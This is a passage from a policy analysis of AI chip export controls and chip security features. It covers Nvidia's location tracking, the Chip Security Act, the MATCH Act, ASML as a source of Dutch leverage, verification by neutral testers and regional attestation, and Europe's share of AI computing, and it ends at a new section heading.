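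Companies reacted similarly. Singtel, the national telecoms operator, rents out GPUs mostly to public bodies and research agencies. It expected little immediate effect but said it would work with the government to obtain the necessary licences, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. An American competitor in the same building could claim the exemption. Kevin Chen, an analyst in Singapore, argues in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on high-end chips, even at the expense of allies and partners.

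Singapore's cooperation fits the view that buyers without a substitute accept what producers impose, but Singapore also had other reasons to cooperate. It looked like a smuggling hub because it accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue while only about 1 percent of the chips stayed in the country. It also wants to protect its reputation as a place to do business. A larger market not suspected of smuggling might have bargained harder.

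The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia also accepted conditions. In May 2025 they made deals with Washington for large shipments of advanced chips, with strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users, according to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq. Both countries had money to spend and ambitious plans for data centres, and they used their buying power to obtain more chips under security terms that addressed American concerns.

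### Nvidia's tracking requirement

On 30 November, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said the requirement should help combat smuggling and diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). In the same statement, it said it would apply the remote-access rule worldwide and urged Congress to give that rule a firmer legal basis.

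Nvidia had taken a smaller step in this direction before. Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol in the service to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. Participation was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

The program that customers install sends data, such as each GPU's identity and condition, to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Customers can use the records to show BIS auditors which GPUs they have and where the GPUs are. The service is free, and Nvidia says it already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

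The requirement is narrower than some headlines suggest. It applies to neoclouds, not to every foreign owner of a GPU, so a university that runs its own cluster seems not to be covered. American cloud companies with data centres in Europe are not covered either. TecnoAndroid points out that knowing where a GPU is does not show who is using it, since a customer on another continent can rent its computing power.

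TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has given neither a start date nor the exact method for verifying location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not described its enforcement procedures or the penalties for refusing. A European neocloud therefore cannot yet tell whether refusing would lead to a warning, the loss of technical support or the loss of its next shipment.

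International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that partners with Nvidia and has a regional hub in Malaysia, would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped its customers get approval for GPUs, its head of global sales, Richard Rudometkin, told Martin. He said this despite worrying that the new American rules were vilifying a whole region. This is only one company, and an American one, but a foreign neocloud that depends on Nvidia's chips has much the same incentive.

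Nvidia's location checks support the argument that producers decide better than the remote-access rule does, because they are a product feature that few owners would ask for. Nvidia imposed them on foreign companies by contract, without waiting for a law and apparently without consulting the governments of the countries where the chips are. It could do so quickly because the software already existed. The announcement is weak evidence of whether Nvidia would be as willing to impose something that required new circuits.

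### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Its original text, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), presented tracking partly as a benefit to other countries, because better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

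Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version contained it, along with two related bills on chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to keep all three in the final package. Eastland reported the next day that negotiators had made minimal changes, but both chambers still had to pass the package.

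The most detailed public wording is in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version he offered for the House defence bill in June. It would require every covered AI chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning some reliable way to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted it. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The options include:

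- periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another organisation that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that measure the delay of signals from trusted servers.

The bill's second option, "attestation", means a company's statement about its inventory, not a cryptographic report from a device. To use it, an American company or its subsidiary would have to show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. American cloud companies could often meet that condition in their foreign data centres. A European company that runs its own GPUs would first need the Commerce Department to recognise it, or another organisation, as reliable.

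The secretary of commerce chooses among the options after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments, and may choose differently for different regions and companies. A country's reputation in Washington could therefore determine whether its data centres face an annual inventory or continuous electronic checks. The bill also requires the secretary to consult industry, technical experts and researchers, but does not list foreign governments.

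All but the last of the deadlines run from the date when the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 210 days | The secretary reports to Congress on the mechanisms that the department plans to propose |
| 270 days | The department publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year | The final rule appears, and exported chips need a mechanism |
| 2 years, then every year for three years | The department assesses whether stronger mechanisms are worthwhile |
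| Up to 2 years after such an assessment | The secretary may require the stronger mechanisms |

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, the basic requirement would apply by December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, found that the committee's version had extended the original deadline from 180 days to one year. She blames industry lobbying for the delay but says this is an assumption.

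Two provisions give buyers a little influence. The first says the regulations must explain how the requirement would work in countries with data privacy or data localisation laws, and must allow flexibility where those laws call for a different approach. A European privacy rule could therefore change how the Commerce Department checks a chip in Europe, though probably not whether it does.

The other provision lets the secretary waive the requirement if it unduly burdens American competitiveness and if other export powers have failed to deal with a large enough volume of foreign chips that fall outside it. The bill therefore allows an exception when buyers have another source of chips, which supports the claim that a substitute matters more than a large market. Under this provision, a European threat to buy elsewhere would have little effect until enough competing chips were available.

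The bill would reverse the pattern that Bradford describes, because Congress would regulate exported chips but not those inside the United States.

### The EU–US joint statement

In a joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025, the European Union said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States to adopt and maintain technology security requirements in line with American ones, so that technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". The United States agreed to try to facilitate chip exports to Europe once those requirements were in place.

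The statement pairs Europe's $40 billion chip purchase with a plan to bring European requirements into line with American ones, and makes American help with exports depend on that alignment. It does not commit the United States to adopt any European requirement for chips in return. A believer in the Brussels effect would expect a buyer spending that much to ask for changes to the product.

The statement does not settle the question, because it is a political declaration, not a treaty, and its verbs are "intends" and "plans". European companies will make most of the purchases, and the Commission cannot order them to buy. The security passage is about keeping technology away from countries such as China, and does not mention location verification or any other chip feature. The EU could therefore align its export controls with Washington's and still make its own demands about confidential computing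 or attestation. It would find it harder to oppose a location check that Washington considered necessary to prevent leakage.

### Where Nvidia and Washington disagree

For most of the period, the producer and its government wanted different things, although this argument has so far treated their aims as the same. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful effort, with White House backing, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The measure would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for AI chips. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it.

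Nvidia resisted endorsing the Chip Security Act. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that in July 2025 industry bodies, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any law passed. Eastland recalls that an industry group that included Nvidia had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet Nvidia already had much of what it needed for tracking, through attestation and the prototype location check on the H100.

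The announcement of November 2026 was therefore a reversal, and its timing suggests why it happened. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, notes that it came a day before lawmakers were due to question the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China. Nvidia now said that it trusted Congress to decide which chips could go to countries of concern, and how many.

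This sequence suggests that the government has more power than Nvidia when it is determined to use it. For years Nvidia had the technical means to track its chips but chose not to make tracking compulsory. It changed course when Congress was about to legislate and the company's reputation was suffering. Nvidia still influenced the result by offering software it had designed before the Commerce Department could specify anything else.

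The American government is not united either. BIS attributed the remote-access rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement between agencies. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved sales of some advanced chips to China, while members of both parties in Congress were pushing for stricter controls. As of November 2026, the administration had commented on the three chip bills without endorsing them.

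These divisions give non-producers some room to influence the standard. Nvidia wants to sell as many chips as possible, so it has a reason to take foreign customers' objections to Washington, where it has lobbyists and access that most foreign governments lack. But this helps a foreign government only when it wants the same thing as the company. Nvidia would probably help Europe resist an intrusive requirement, but has less reason to help it obtain a costly one that customers would not pay for.

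### Kill switches and the distrust of foreign buyers

The treatment of remote disabling in the Chip Security Act may be an example of this indirect influence. The original bill would have had the Commerce Department assess additional mechanisms, including ones that could modify how a chip works. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* said that these could slow the chip down or include a kill switch, which would let someone disable it remotely. Huizenga's more cautious June 2026 text says that nothing in it directs the secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or one that confines a chip to a particular area. It also does not direct the secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

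Nvidia had meanwhile campaigned against kill switches. In August 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, it said that they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". According to Transformer, the company feared losing the trust of overseas customers, and with it part of its market. On this account, Nvidia took this concern to Washington, and Congress softened the bill.

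The account is plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial. Nvidia's public argument was mainly about security. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reports the company's claim that a kill switch would give hackers a way into the chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised a similar objection. American customers have as much reason to worry about hackers as foreign customers do. Huizenga's text gives no reason for the limit, though it mentions kill switches together with mechanisms that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Congress might have written the same words even if no foreign buyer had complained.

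If distrust abroad did play a part, the best-documented distrust came from China, which makes its own AI chips. A European government with the same worry would have had less leverage.

The limit states only that the bill does not direct the secretary to require a kill switch, so it does not forbid one. The later assessments could still lead to stronger mechanisms, and a future Congress could remove the limit. A country that wanted lasting protection would need to verify, with the designer's cooperation, that the chips it bought could not be disabled remotely.

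## The case for influence through inputs and joint work

Nvidia and Washington can ignore a European request for a new chip feature if Europe has nothing they need. On the third view, a country without chip designers should therefore supply something that the producers cannot easily replace. That could be a machine for making chips, a component of the safety feature, or an independent check that rival governments trust.

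### Building part of the safety mechanism

*Strengthening AI trustworthiness*, a report by the think tank Centre for Future Generations on technologies the EU should invest in, makes this case for hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip features that let someone verify or limit how a chip is used. It praises the EU for the AI Act and for raising money for data centres, but argues that "capital investment and regulatory leadership are not enough" to deal with advanced AI's security problems. No company yet sells a complete mechanism, so Europe could still become the leading supplier. If governments later made such mechanisms compulsory, that supplier might become impossible to bypass in the AI chip market.

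The think tank estimates that the position could be worth roughly €13 billion to €75 billion a year in 2034. It assumes that the mechanisms capture 1 to 6 percent of annual GPU sales, which are projected to grow from €90 billion in 2025 to €1.3 trillion in 2034. The percentages are a guess, since the product has no market yet. For safety standards, the money matters less than who designs the mechanisms. A European designer could decide what they measure and publish the design, so that European authorities would not have to rely on an American company's account of how they work.

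The report identifies several obstacles. Success would require cooperation with American partners on regulation, standards, development and getting the mechanisms into products. The EU also lacks a concentration of engineers with the right skills. The technology is unproven. Attackers might get around it, it might cost too much, and cautious customers might refuse to use a chip that reports on them.

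Demand is another problem. The think tank expects the mechanisms to have a negligible effect unless international rules require them in a significant share of the market. The argument is partly circular, because Europe is supposed to build the mechanisms to gain influence that regulation alone does not provide, yet few people would buy them without regulation. It suggests that secure European data centres could be the first customers, which would help to demonstrate the technology but would not oblige Nvidia to adopt it.

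One route that depends less on Nvidia is to modify the network card, which connects a server to other machines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* identifies this card as the most promising component for outsiders to change. Petrie and colleagues suggest that in an early version of flexHEG, a modified card could do the guarantee processor's job for a whole server. Installing it in large data centres would still require substantial cooperation from chip designers or data-centre operators. European law can reach operators in Frankfurt or Paris more easily than it can reach designers in California. But this would make only servers in Europe safer, while buyers elsewhere would get the same Nvidia products as before.

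### Strategic indispensability

*Submission to the European Commission's public consultation for the Chips Act*, also from the Centre for Future Generations, extends the argument to the whole supply chain. Strategic indispensability means holding a position for which others have no substitute, so that cutting the holder off would hurt them too much. The alternative is self-sufficiency. The EU has aimed for 20 percent of world chip production by 2030, but the Commission's own research projects 11.7 percent. ASML estimates that reaching the target would cost more than €250 billion, and Europe would still depend on other countries for the rest of the supply chain.

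The think tank would rather protect what others already need from Europe. Besides ASML, it lists Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, Trumpf, which makes high-power lasers, and imec, a Belgian institute that helps develop future chipmaking processes. It would also invest in technologies that could become bottlenecks, such as optical links built into a chip's package and precise methods of stacking chips.

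Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion and describes three ways indispensability helps. Other governments need Europe's cooperation for their own policies, as the United States does when it wants to keep lithography machines out of China. Europe can threaten to retaliate if someone cuts off its supplies. Countries that rely on European inputs also have a commercial interest in keeping Europe supplied and stable.

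Both texts are mainly about getting chips, and neither claims that ASML's position would let Europe choose the chips' security features. The Centre for Future Generations comes closest when it remarks that imec shows how public research can influence technology through patents, start-ups and standards. Engineers who help to develop an optical link could propose how it should encrypt data before any company has settled on a design. This influence is slow and hard to measure, but it suits the problem better than a threat.

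### Testing the ASML lever

The Netherlands has the strongest lever of any non-producer in ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. For a Dutch threat to change a chip's features, however, four things would have to happen:

1. The Dutch government stops ASML from delivering machines, or maintaining them, for TSMC.
2. TSMC persuades Nvidia to change the design or firmware.
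3. Nvidia adds the feature in a form that European authorities can check.
4. Washington accepts the change and does not retaliate against ASML or the Netherlands.

The Dutch government could begin without asking the EU. The EU's Dual-Use Regulation harmonises the rules for exporting sensitive technology, but national governments apply them and decide on licences. This lets the Netherlands act quickly, but it also lets the United States put pressure on the Netherlands alone. The Centre for Future Generations therefore wants the EU to coordinate these decisions. It cites a workshop at which legal and compliance staff from ten European chip companies and research organisations rated the current system 2.78 out of 10 and a unified one 6.44. They predicted that centralised decisions would more than double Europe's negotiating leverage with the United States. This was a small group's guess, although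 its members deal with export controls at work.

Bruegel is more cautious, because national intelligence services hold much of the information needed for export decisions, and Brussels is further from the companies. It suggests a compromise in which governments keep the final decision but share information and hear the Commission's opinion on cross-border cases.

The threat would be very expensive to carry out. ASML's revenue in 2025 was €32.7 billion, of which 33 percent came from China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Customers outside China therefore brought in about €22 billion:

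€32.7 billion × 0.67 ≈ €21.9 billion

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) puts the Chinese share at 29.1 percent, which would make the remainder slightly larger. ASML sells almost nothing in Europe (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026), so most of that remainder comes from the foreign chipmakers that a broad threat would have to target. A threat against TSMC alone would put less revenue at risk, but it would endanger Europe's own supply of AI chips.

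Refusing to deliver new machines would also take time to hurt TSMC, because it could keep using the ones it has. Ending maintenance would probably work faster. IO+ reports that yields in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's support. If the same happened in Taiwan, European data centres would be among those waiting longer for chips.

The Centre for Future Generations itself regards halting lithography exports as a last resort that lacks credibility in most trade disputes, because the retaliation would be severe. A recent Dutch dispute with China shows how quickly a government that intervenes in a supply chain can face retaliation through it. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government froze the assets of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes older types of chip, after the company began moving production know-how to China. Beijing blocked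 exports of Nexperia chips cut and packaged at a Chinese plant. European carmakers panicked, and the Netherlands suspended its intervention, as Bruegel recounts.

Europe could try milder measures. The think tank's options include limiting access to joint research, restricting patent licences, and controlling exports of etching gases, vacuum valves and specialised optics. Suspending maintenance of installed ASML machines is the harshest option on its list. Threats to use the milder measures are more believable because Europe could bear the consequences, but their mildness also makes them easier for Nvidia or Washington to tolerate.

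Even a believable threat to withhold chipmaking machines would work better in a dispute over chip supply than in one over chip features. If Washington stopped AI chip exports to Europe, Europe would have less to lose by withholding the machines, because it would already have lost the chips, and everyone could see whether shipments had resumed. If Europe used the threat to demand a different attestation scheme, it would risk a supply of chips that it still had. Nvidia could also add the scheme and weaken it in a later firmware update, so European engineers would have to keep checking, and Europe might have to repeat the threat for the next generation of chips.

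A trade looks more promising than a threat, because the US government has repeatedly wanted Dutch help against China. Under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. In 2023 it also restricted exports of the most advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use an older technology. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the EU should make such decisions collectively and ask for guaranteed chip supplies in return. The EU could also ask for a say in which checks the Commerce Department chooses under the Chip Security Act.

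There is a small precedent for a country gaining authority over licences by aligning its rules with Washington's. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X, the licensing of two ASML models moved from the American government to the Dutch government in September 2024, after the Netherlands updated its own controls.

### The MATCH Act

The Netherlands can make this kind of trade only while Washington needs its consent. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make that consent less valuable and take away much of the Netherlands' bargaining power, even though the bill covers machines sold to China, not security features in AI chips.

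The bill's sponsors introduced it in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two sets of restrictions in the bill. One would ban exports of immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind of DUV machine, to any customer in China. The other would restrict equipment, spare parts and servicing for the plants of five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC.

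The Commerce Department would have 150 days to persuade allied suppliers, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt equivalent controls. According to Zhang, the Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days, for a total of about eight months. The department would have to impose its own restrictions on the foreign equipment if the talks failed, diplomatic options were exhausted, and more delay would materially undermine American security. It could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines because they contain American technology, and much the same reasoning puts GPUs made in Taiwan under American law. An ally could therefore write its own rules, but only if they had roughly the effect Congress wanted.

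The Dutch government has objected loudly to the US bill to curb ASML's sales. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). A day earlier, the foreign minister said his government was focused on stopping the bill. The government prefers to decide on licences case by case. Zhang, Quell and IO+ describe protests and lobbying, but none mentions a Dutch threat to withhold machines from American or Taiwanese chipmakers. If the Netherlands will not make that threat when ASML's own sales are at stake, it is unlikely to make it over a feature in Nvidia's chips.

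The bill is close to becoming law, because congressional leaders have agreed to put it in the same pending defence package as the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports that toolmakers won one concession, which would let them service restricted machines in China with American permission. Earlier wording would have blocked them from doing so. Dutch objections may have helped, but American toolmakers wanted changes too. Applied Materials, for instance, depends on Chinese customers even more than ASML does, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

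Restrictions also give customers a reason to find another supplier. One broker estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, and Hindustan Times predicts that the MATCH Act will speed this up. ASML's EUV machines are much harder to copy than most chipmaking tools, but using ASML as leverage against allies would still give them a reason to look for alternatives, which would weaken Europe's position.

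### Outsiders as designers and testers

Non-producers could also help make verification hardware easier to trust. If the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs and wanted to use chips to prove that both were complying, each government would distrust a guarantee processor designed in the other's country. Engineers from a country outside the rivalry could help design the processor, look for flaws in it, or test the finished product.

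Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, explain how rivals might come to trust such hardware. They take hidden weaknesses seriously, noting speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They consider several approaches:

- **Reviewing an existing design.** International experts examine it in detail, and the designers have to justify each choice. This works best for software and chip logic, because experts can check much of it after the fact.
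- **Designing a new one together.** This suits the tamper-proof enclosure, since nobody can prove mathematically that a physical barrier is secure.
- **Duplicating the parts.** Each bloc supplies its own guarantee processor, all data passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ.

Outsiders could contribute a lot to the first two approaches, but the duplicate design needs them much less, because each bloc's processor guards against a backdoor in the other's. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device if they believed that the blocs would not collude. Duplication would raise costs, perhaps from 5 to 10 percent of the AI chip's price in the paper's illustration, but rivals might prefer the extra cost to relying on a third country.

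Manufacturing offers more work for outsiders. Aarne and Petrie want someone other than the manufacturer to test every guarantee processor, and representatives of an international body to watch production on site. They also suggest locking factory equipment so that it can make only the approved design until the body's representative authorises a change. The paper does not mention ASML here, but toolmakers would presumably help build these locks. This would give the Netherlands a direct role in hardware verification without requiring it to make threats.

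Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. If each device has a probability p of selection and a cheat has compromised n devices, the chance of selecting at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If inspectors sampled one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of selecting at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Sampling one in a hundred would raise the chance of selecting at least one of those 100 to 63 percent. Laboratories in non-producer countries could help with the extra work, assuming they could tell a compromised chip from a good one. Sampling would still be unlikely to find a single compromised device, which Aarne and Petrie say might be enough to steal a powerful model.

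### Regional attestation authorities

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for giving poorer countries a role. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, suggests setting up attestation authorities under regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN in Southeast Asia and Mercosur in South America. These authorities would verify that hardware complied with agreed rules, handle disputes and adapt standards to local law. Smaller countries would pool their experts in consortia modelled on the regional registries that distribute internet addresses. Gomes warns that without such institutions, the Global South would get verification systems that it "can use but cannot govern".

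These authorities would support a global body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Chips would routinely produce signed records of how much computing power developers used for training. Inspectors would look more closely if the records did not match a developer's declarations. If violations continued, the developer could lose its certification, and governments could eventually take coordinated action.

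A regional authority could start with existing attestation by running its own verifier for Nvidia GPUs and rejecting those with the wrong firmware, but it would still depend on Nvidia's certificates. Gomes wants open standards for verification so that no single company controls compliance, while letting manufacturers patent their own implementations. Nvidia would have to agree to this, or a government with power over Nvidia would have to require it.

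Gomes accepts that adoption is the main difficulty and that the plan depends on very few companies, essentially Nvidia and TSMC. He expects manufacturers to prefer one multilateral standard to many national ones, and suggests that governments relax export controls for chips with certified safety features. The incentive to prefer a single standard is weak if Nvidia can cheaply vary its firmware by country, and the relaxation of export controls depends on the US government.

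Most of the world's AI computing is also outside the regions these authorities would cover. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of global GPU cluster performance and China about 15 percent, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. Regional authorities could protect their members' interests at home, but they could not reassure the United States and China about each other unless both let them into their data centres.

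### What middle powers have enacted

Countries might have more influence as a coalition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines what rules such a coalition could build on. It defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no developer of the most advanced models but matters as a market, regional power or regulator. The definition concerns models, not chips, so a country that makes chips could also qualify.

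A review of the primary legal and policy texts of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, recorded provisions on assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five of them had more than one provision in each. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

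These findings come from a working paper with data up to July 2026 and do not cover chip rules. Even so, governments that have mostly avoided binding duties for model developers do not look ready to impose joint requirements on Nvidia, and such requirements would be harder to write and enforce.

The results are more encouraging for shared testing. When these jurisdictions deal with models directly, they tend to build the capacity to observe them. Almost none of their evaluation bodies can act on their findings, but a laboratory does not need enforcement powers to take apart a guarantee processor and publish the results. Schwab and colleagues argue that middle powers acting alone can build the "operational machinery" around treaties that bind leading developers, though they cannot write such treaties.

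Others doubt that the coalition would get far. Schwab and colleagues report that the analyst Anton Leicht thinks middle powers should concentrate on domestic use of AI, because trying to constrain leading AI developers is counterproductive. Chatham House, a British think tank, expects meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where existing institutions can support it. A more hopeful view is that voluntary commitments will gradually turn into shared tests and market expectations. Common methods for testing chips would be a sensible start in either case, since they could be useful before a crisis and ready when one came.

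### Whether the producers want an agreement

Neutral testers are of little use if the United States and China do not want to verify anything. Petrie and colleagues largely concede this, since they consider a comprehensive agreement very unlikely unless major states become convinced that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology. Even after signing an agreement, a chipmaking country could gradually leave it by producing new chips without the mechanism.

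They also think it would be extremely difficult to find a third party that every major power would trust to inspect and enforce. This is partly why they propose flexHEG, a device that would do both jobs itself. Outside countries would then have the smaller task of helping both sides confirm for themselves that the device works as claimed.

In a simple game-theoretic model, an agreement between AI powers holds under three conditions. Others must detect cheating fast enough that a cheat has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the AI race. The powers must see at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe without coordination. And they must consider winning no more than about 1.5 times as good as keeping the current balance of power. Neutral inspectors could help with detection and perhaps provide evidence about the risk, but they could do little about how much Washington or Beijing wanted to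 win.

European neutrality is also questionable. The EU has said it plans to align its technology security requirements with Washington's, and Chinese officials have protested Dutch export controls. Each time the Netherlands restricts ASML's sales to China in return for American concessions, it gives Beijing another reason to distrust a Dutch laboratory. Brazil might look more neutral to both sides, but it has no equivalent of ASML or imec.

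The best reply to the objection is that governments may change their minds faster than engineers can build the hardware. If an accident suddenly made Washington and Beijing want an agreement, a country with a tested design could have more influence than ever before. But Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with an interim standard based on existing technology. Unless outsiders had something ready by then, that technology would probably come from the producers.

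## Market size and separate versions of a chip

Whether a large market can set the standard depends most on what share of the world's AI chips go there and how much a separate version would cost. Nvidia can afford to lose a small market. If a separate version is cheap, Nvidia can obey European law in Europe and change nothing elsewhere.

### Regional shares of AI computing

Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's future with AI. That figure includes Norway and the United Kingdom, so the EU's own share is smaller. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, places almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters in the United States. For the Gulf, India and Japan, the available evidence is mainly announcements and counts of sites, some of them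 from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the United Nations' telecoms agency.

| Region | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost 75% | Advanced AI clusters, May 2025 |
| China | 5% or 11.5% | Current AI computing, by performance or by electrical power |
| Europe, with the UK and Norway | About 5% | Current AI computing |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 8.5 gigawatts (GW) | Large projects announced |
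| India | 5 GW | Large projects announced |
| Japan | At least 4 | AI data centres |

China has two figures because its chips use more electricity for the same work. Europe and China are about level in performance, which matters more here. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total at the computing power of 17.1 million H100 GPUs ("H100-equivalents"), so 5 percent would be about 855,000.

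Europe's 5 percent is an assumption, and it may be too high. Europe 2031's database of AI data centres implies that Europe will have about 2 GW at the end of 2026. The world had about 30 GW at the start of the year, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year:

2 ÷ (30 × 2.2) ≈ 3%

The database may miss some sites, so the true share could be anywhere between these figures or a little above them.

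The Gulf and Indian projects are much larger than anything now running in Europe, but companies have only announced them, and Europe 2031 accepts that they are more likely to fail than American or European ones. The Japanese count does not distinguish small sites from huge ones. The figures Gomes cites give a rough ceiling, since they leave about a tenth of GPU cluster performance for all countries except the United States and China. If Europe has half of that tenth, the Gulf, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada and all the remaining countries share the other half.

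A producer deciding whether to obey a European rule would look at Europe's share of new sales, which can differ from its share of the chips already running. Europe 2031 expects Europe to reach 8 percent of world capacity in 2028 and then fall to slightly above 5 percent by 2031. To rise from 5 to 8 percent of a growing total, Europe would have to buy more than 8 percent of new chips for a while. Its bargaining position might therefore be strongest in the next two years.

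### What Nvidia's sales figures measure

Nvidia's accounts give a very different impression. In its filing for the three months to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) divided its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters:

| Headquarters | Revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $60.1 billion | 62% |
| Taiwan | $27.0 billion | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | $7.9 billion | 8% |
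| Everywhere else | $1.3 billion | 1% |

The last row covers all of Europe, the Gulf, India and Japan. It greatly understates how many chips go there, because Nvidia counts only its direct customers, many of which are server builders and distributors. If a Taiwanese company buys GPUs, builds servers and ships them to Munich, Nvidia records a sale to Taiwan. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that three direct customers made up about 36 percent of revenue in the following quarter, and these may not be the companies that use the chips.

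The buyer of a chip can be in a different country from the chip itself. *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* (Soares, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nscale will start with more than 12,600 Nvidia GPUs at a data centre in Sines, Portugal, and expand to more than 66,000 from 2027, all for Microsoft. The chips will be in the EU, but an American company will use them, and Nvidia's accounts might show the sale under a third country.

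The Chinese row is just as hard to interpret. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said on the company's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that sales of H200 chips to customers in China were less than 1 percent of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. Most of the $7.9 billion in that row must therefore be for other products, or for chips that Chinese companies use or resell elsewhere. Smuggled chips are counted under the country of the company that first bought them. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total.

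Comparisons over time are risky too. Nvidia changed its method in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to *Segment Information* (2026), part of its annual accounts, so the 22 percent of revenue it once reported for Singapore cannot be compared with the figures above.

Europe's bargaining power also depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI (2026) found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. If a European rule stopped Microsoft from installing new Nvidia GPUs in Portugal, Microsoft could install them in Texas, and Nvidia would still make the sale. Deutsche Telekom, which is building a data centre in Munich with nearly 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, could not move so easily. Nvidia would therefore lose little by withholding some of the chips in Europe's 5 percent, but it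 could lose sales by withholding the rest.

### A model of the producer's choice

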